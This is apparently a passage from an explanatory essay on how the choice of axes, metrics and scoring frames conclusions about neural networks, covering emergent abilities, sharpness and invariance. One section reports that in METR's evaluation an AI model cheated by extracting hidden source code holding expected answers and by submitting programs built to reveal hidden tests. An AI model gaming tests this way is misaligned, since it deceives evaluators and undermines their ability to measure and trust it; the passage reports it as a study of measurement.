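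This approach also depends less on the choice of axes. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix $D$ and replace the weights $W$ with $WD^{-1}$, the piece $\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$ becomes $\mathbf{u}_c(\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}D^{-1})$. This new piece still has rank one, and setting it to zero has the same effect on the output as before.

The requirement that unnecessary pieces can be switched off "in any combination" is supposed to prevent splitting, but it holds only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to switch off supposedly unnecessary pieces. After 20 steps of searching, the divergence between the damaged model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, and the text the damaged model wrote was not complete nonsense. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25 and the predictions no longer matched. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that withstanding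 every combination isn't necessarily desirable.

### Ten tokens in a row

The choice of measure can change a description as much as the choice of axes. Suppose a model must produce a ten-token answer and gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
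|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

If models improve gradually with size, moving from the top row to the bottom, the middle column falls steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 200 questions, a model in the top row has an 82 per cent chance of scoring exactly zero, so the score doesn't reflect its half-correct answers.

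*Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities of large language models, such as multi-step reasoning, are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly above a certain size. They called these abilities emergent. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from scores that count only perfect answers. When they rescored the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right, performance improved smoothly with model size. They didn't deny that some jumps could be genuine.

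Their argument gives a good reason to distrust a jump in exact-match scores, but it doesn't cover every case. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), looked at multiple-choice exams, where the answer is a single choice and the score doesn't depend on a long product of probabilities. They measured accuracy and two continuous quantities, the probability that a model gave to the right option and the squared error of its probabilities. They plotted these scores against the model's loss on ordinary text instead of its size, and all three began to improve only once the loss had dropped below a certain value.

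Critics have also questioned how Schaeffer's group decided what counts as a jump. The group used an "emergence score", which divides the total gain by the median step from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 sudden. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, where jumps remained after the change of metric.

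*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on networks that were trained to add and differ only in their random starting weights. To avoid thresholds, it scores each network by its largest loss on any token. The scores still fall into two clusters, one of networks that learned the task and one of networks that didn't, with few in between. Averaging over such networks can make an abrupt change look gradual. If the share of successful networks rose gradually from 20 to 80 per cent with size, average performance would improve smoothly although no network had learned gradually.

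*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the vocabulary of the text and the length of its words, change abruptly at the same time. A jump that appears in several unrelated measures is hard to attribute to the choice of any one of them. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attribute supposedly emergent abilities to learning from examples in the prompt, combined with memory and knowledge of language. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking whether a jump persists when the metric, the prompt and the selection of test questions change, and looking for a mechanism behind it. Schaeffer's group was right about the metric in many cases, but the conclusion that emergent abilities are a mirage is too broad.

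### Three scores for one model

In the ten-token example, anyone who kept the record of individual tokens could convert one score into the other. Sometimes the difficulty is deciding what to record.

METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, summarizes a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempts more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes successfully 50 per cent of the time.

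In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests. The time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
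|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task within the rules. This can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means, and gives a figure well outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the attempts out is also not neutral, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon.

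METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. An announcement that gave only "11 hours" or only "270 hours" would have described the same experiment but left readers with quite different ideas of what the model can do.

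### Facts that survive a change of frame

Invariance offers a test for all these cases. State the fact, change the frame, and see whether the fact is still true.

| Statement | Change of frame | Still true? |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read whether a text is about sport | Any invertible mixing of the activations | Yes |
| The directions for sport and money are perpendicular | Rotation | Yes |
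| The same | Stretching one axis | No |
| A ReLU unit's outgoing weight is 2 | Rescaling the unit | No |
| A ReLU unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight is 2 | Rescaling the unit | Yes |
| Model A is better than model B at ten-token answers | Scoring by $p$ or by $p^{10}$ | Yes |
| The improvement from B to A is large | Scoring by $p$ or by $p^{10}$ | Not necessarily |

The probe passes because its weights can compensate for the mixing, just as the next layer's can. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a related result for two separate models that behave identically. Under standard assumptions, an invertible linear map plus a fixed shift converts the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. A linear probe that works on one model's final layer therefore has a counterpart that works on the other's, but cosines between activations may differ across the two models.

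The test only makes sense for a stated set of changes. If we required a fact to hold under every change that preserves behaviour, we would rule out every fact about mechanisms. The two toy networks that detect whether $a$ and $b$ differ, for example, behave alike but use different procedures. No reordering or rescaling turns one into the other, so the difference between them holds under the changes that matter for a mechanistic account, which are those that merely relabel a network.

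Some researchers want to remove the arbitrary choices. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) proposes rewriting a transformer's calculations using only invariant quantities, as physicists do in some field theories. Others choose a convenient frame and use it throughout. A transformer could carry out a simple procedure while rotating its internal axes between layers, which would make the procedure hard to recognize. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) avoids this by making every layer respect the task's symmetries, so the steps can be compared.

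The sharpness of a minimum, meaning the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most, depends on a network's parameters and not only on the function it computes. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $uv$, the right multiplier is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-uv)^2$. The sharpness at a minimum is then $u^2+v^2$. With $u=v=1$ the sharpness is 2. With $u=10$ and $v=0.1$ the network computes the same function, but the sharpness is about 100. Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that rescaling a ReLU network's parameters can make its minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing the function it computes.

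Yet gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 is stable only up to a sharpness of 40. Each step near the first minimum reduces a small error in the steepest direction by a tenth, while each step near the second makes it four times as large and reverses its sign. Gradient descent depends on the coordinates, as sharpness does, because it takes its steps in them. Predicting whether training will be stable therefore requires the sharpness in the coordinates that the training program uses.

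The right measure also depends on the purpose. A customer who needs a ten-digit account number can't use one with nine correct digits, so the right score is the chance of a fully correct answer, even though it exaggerates how suddenly models improve. Everyone can also agree on a fact that isn't invariant. For example, an astronomer on the Sun could calculate the dates on which Mars moves backwards as seen from the Earth.
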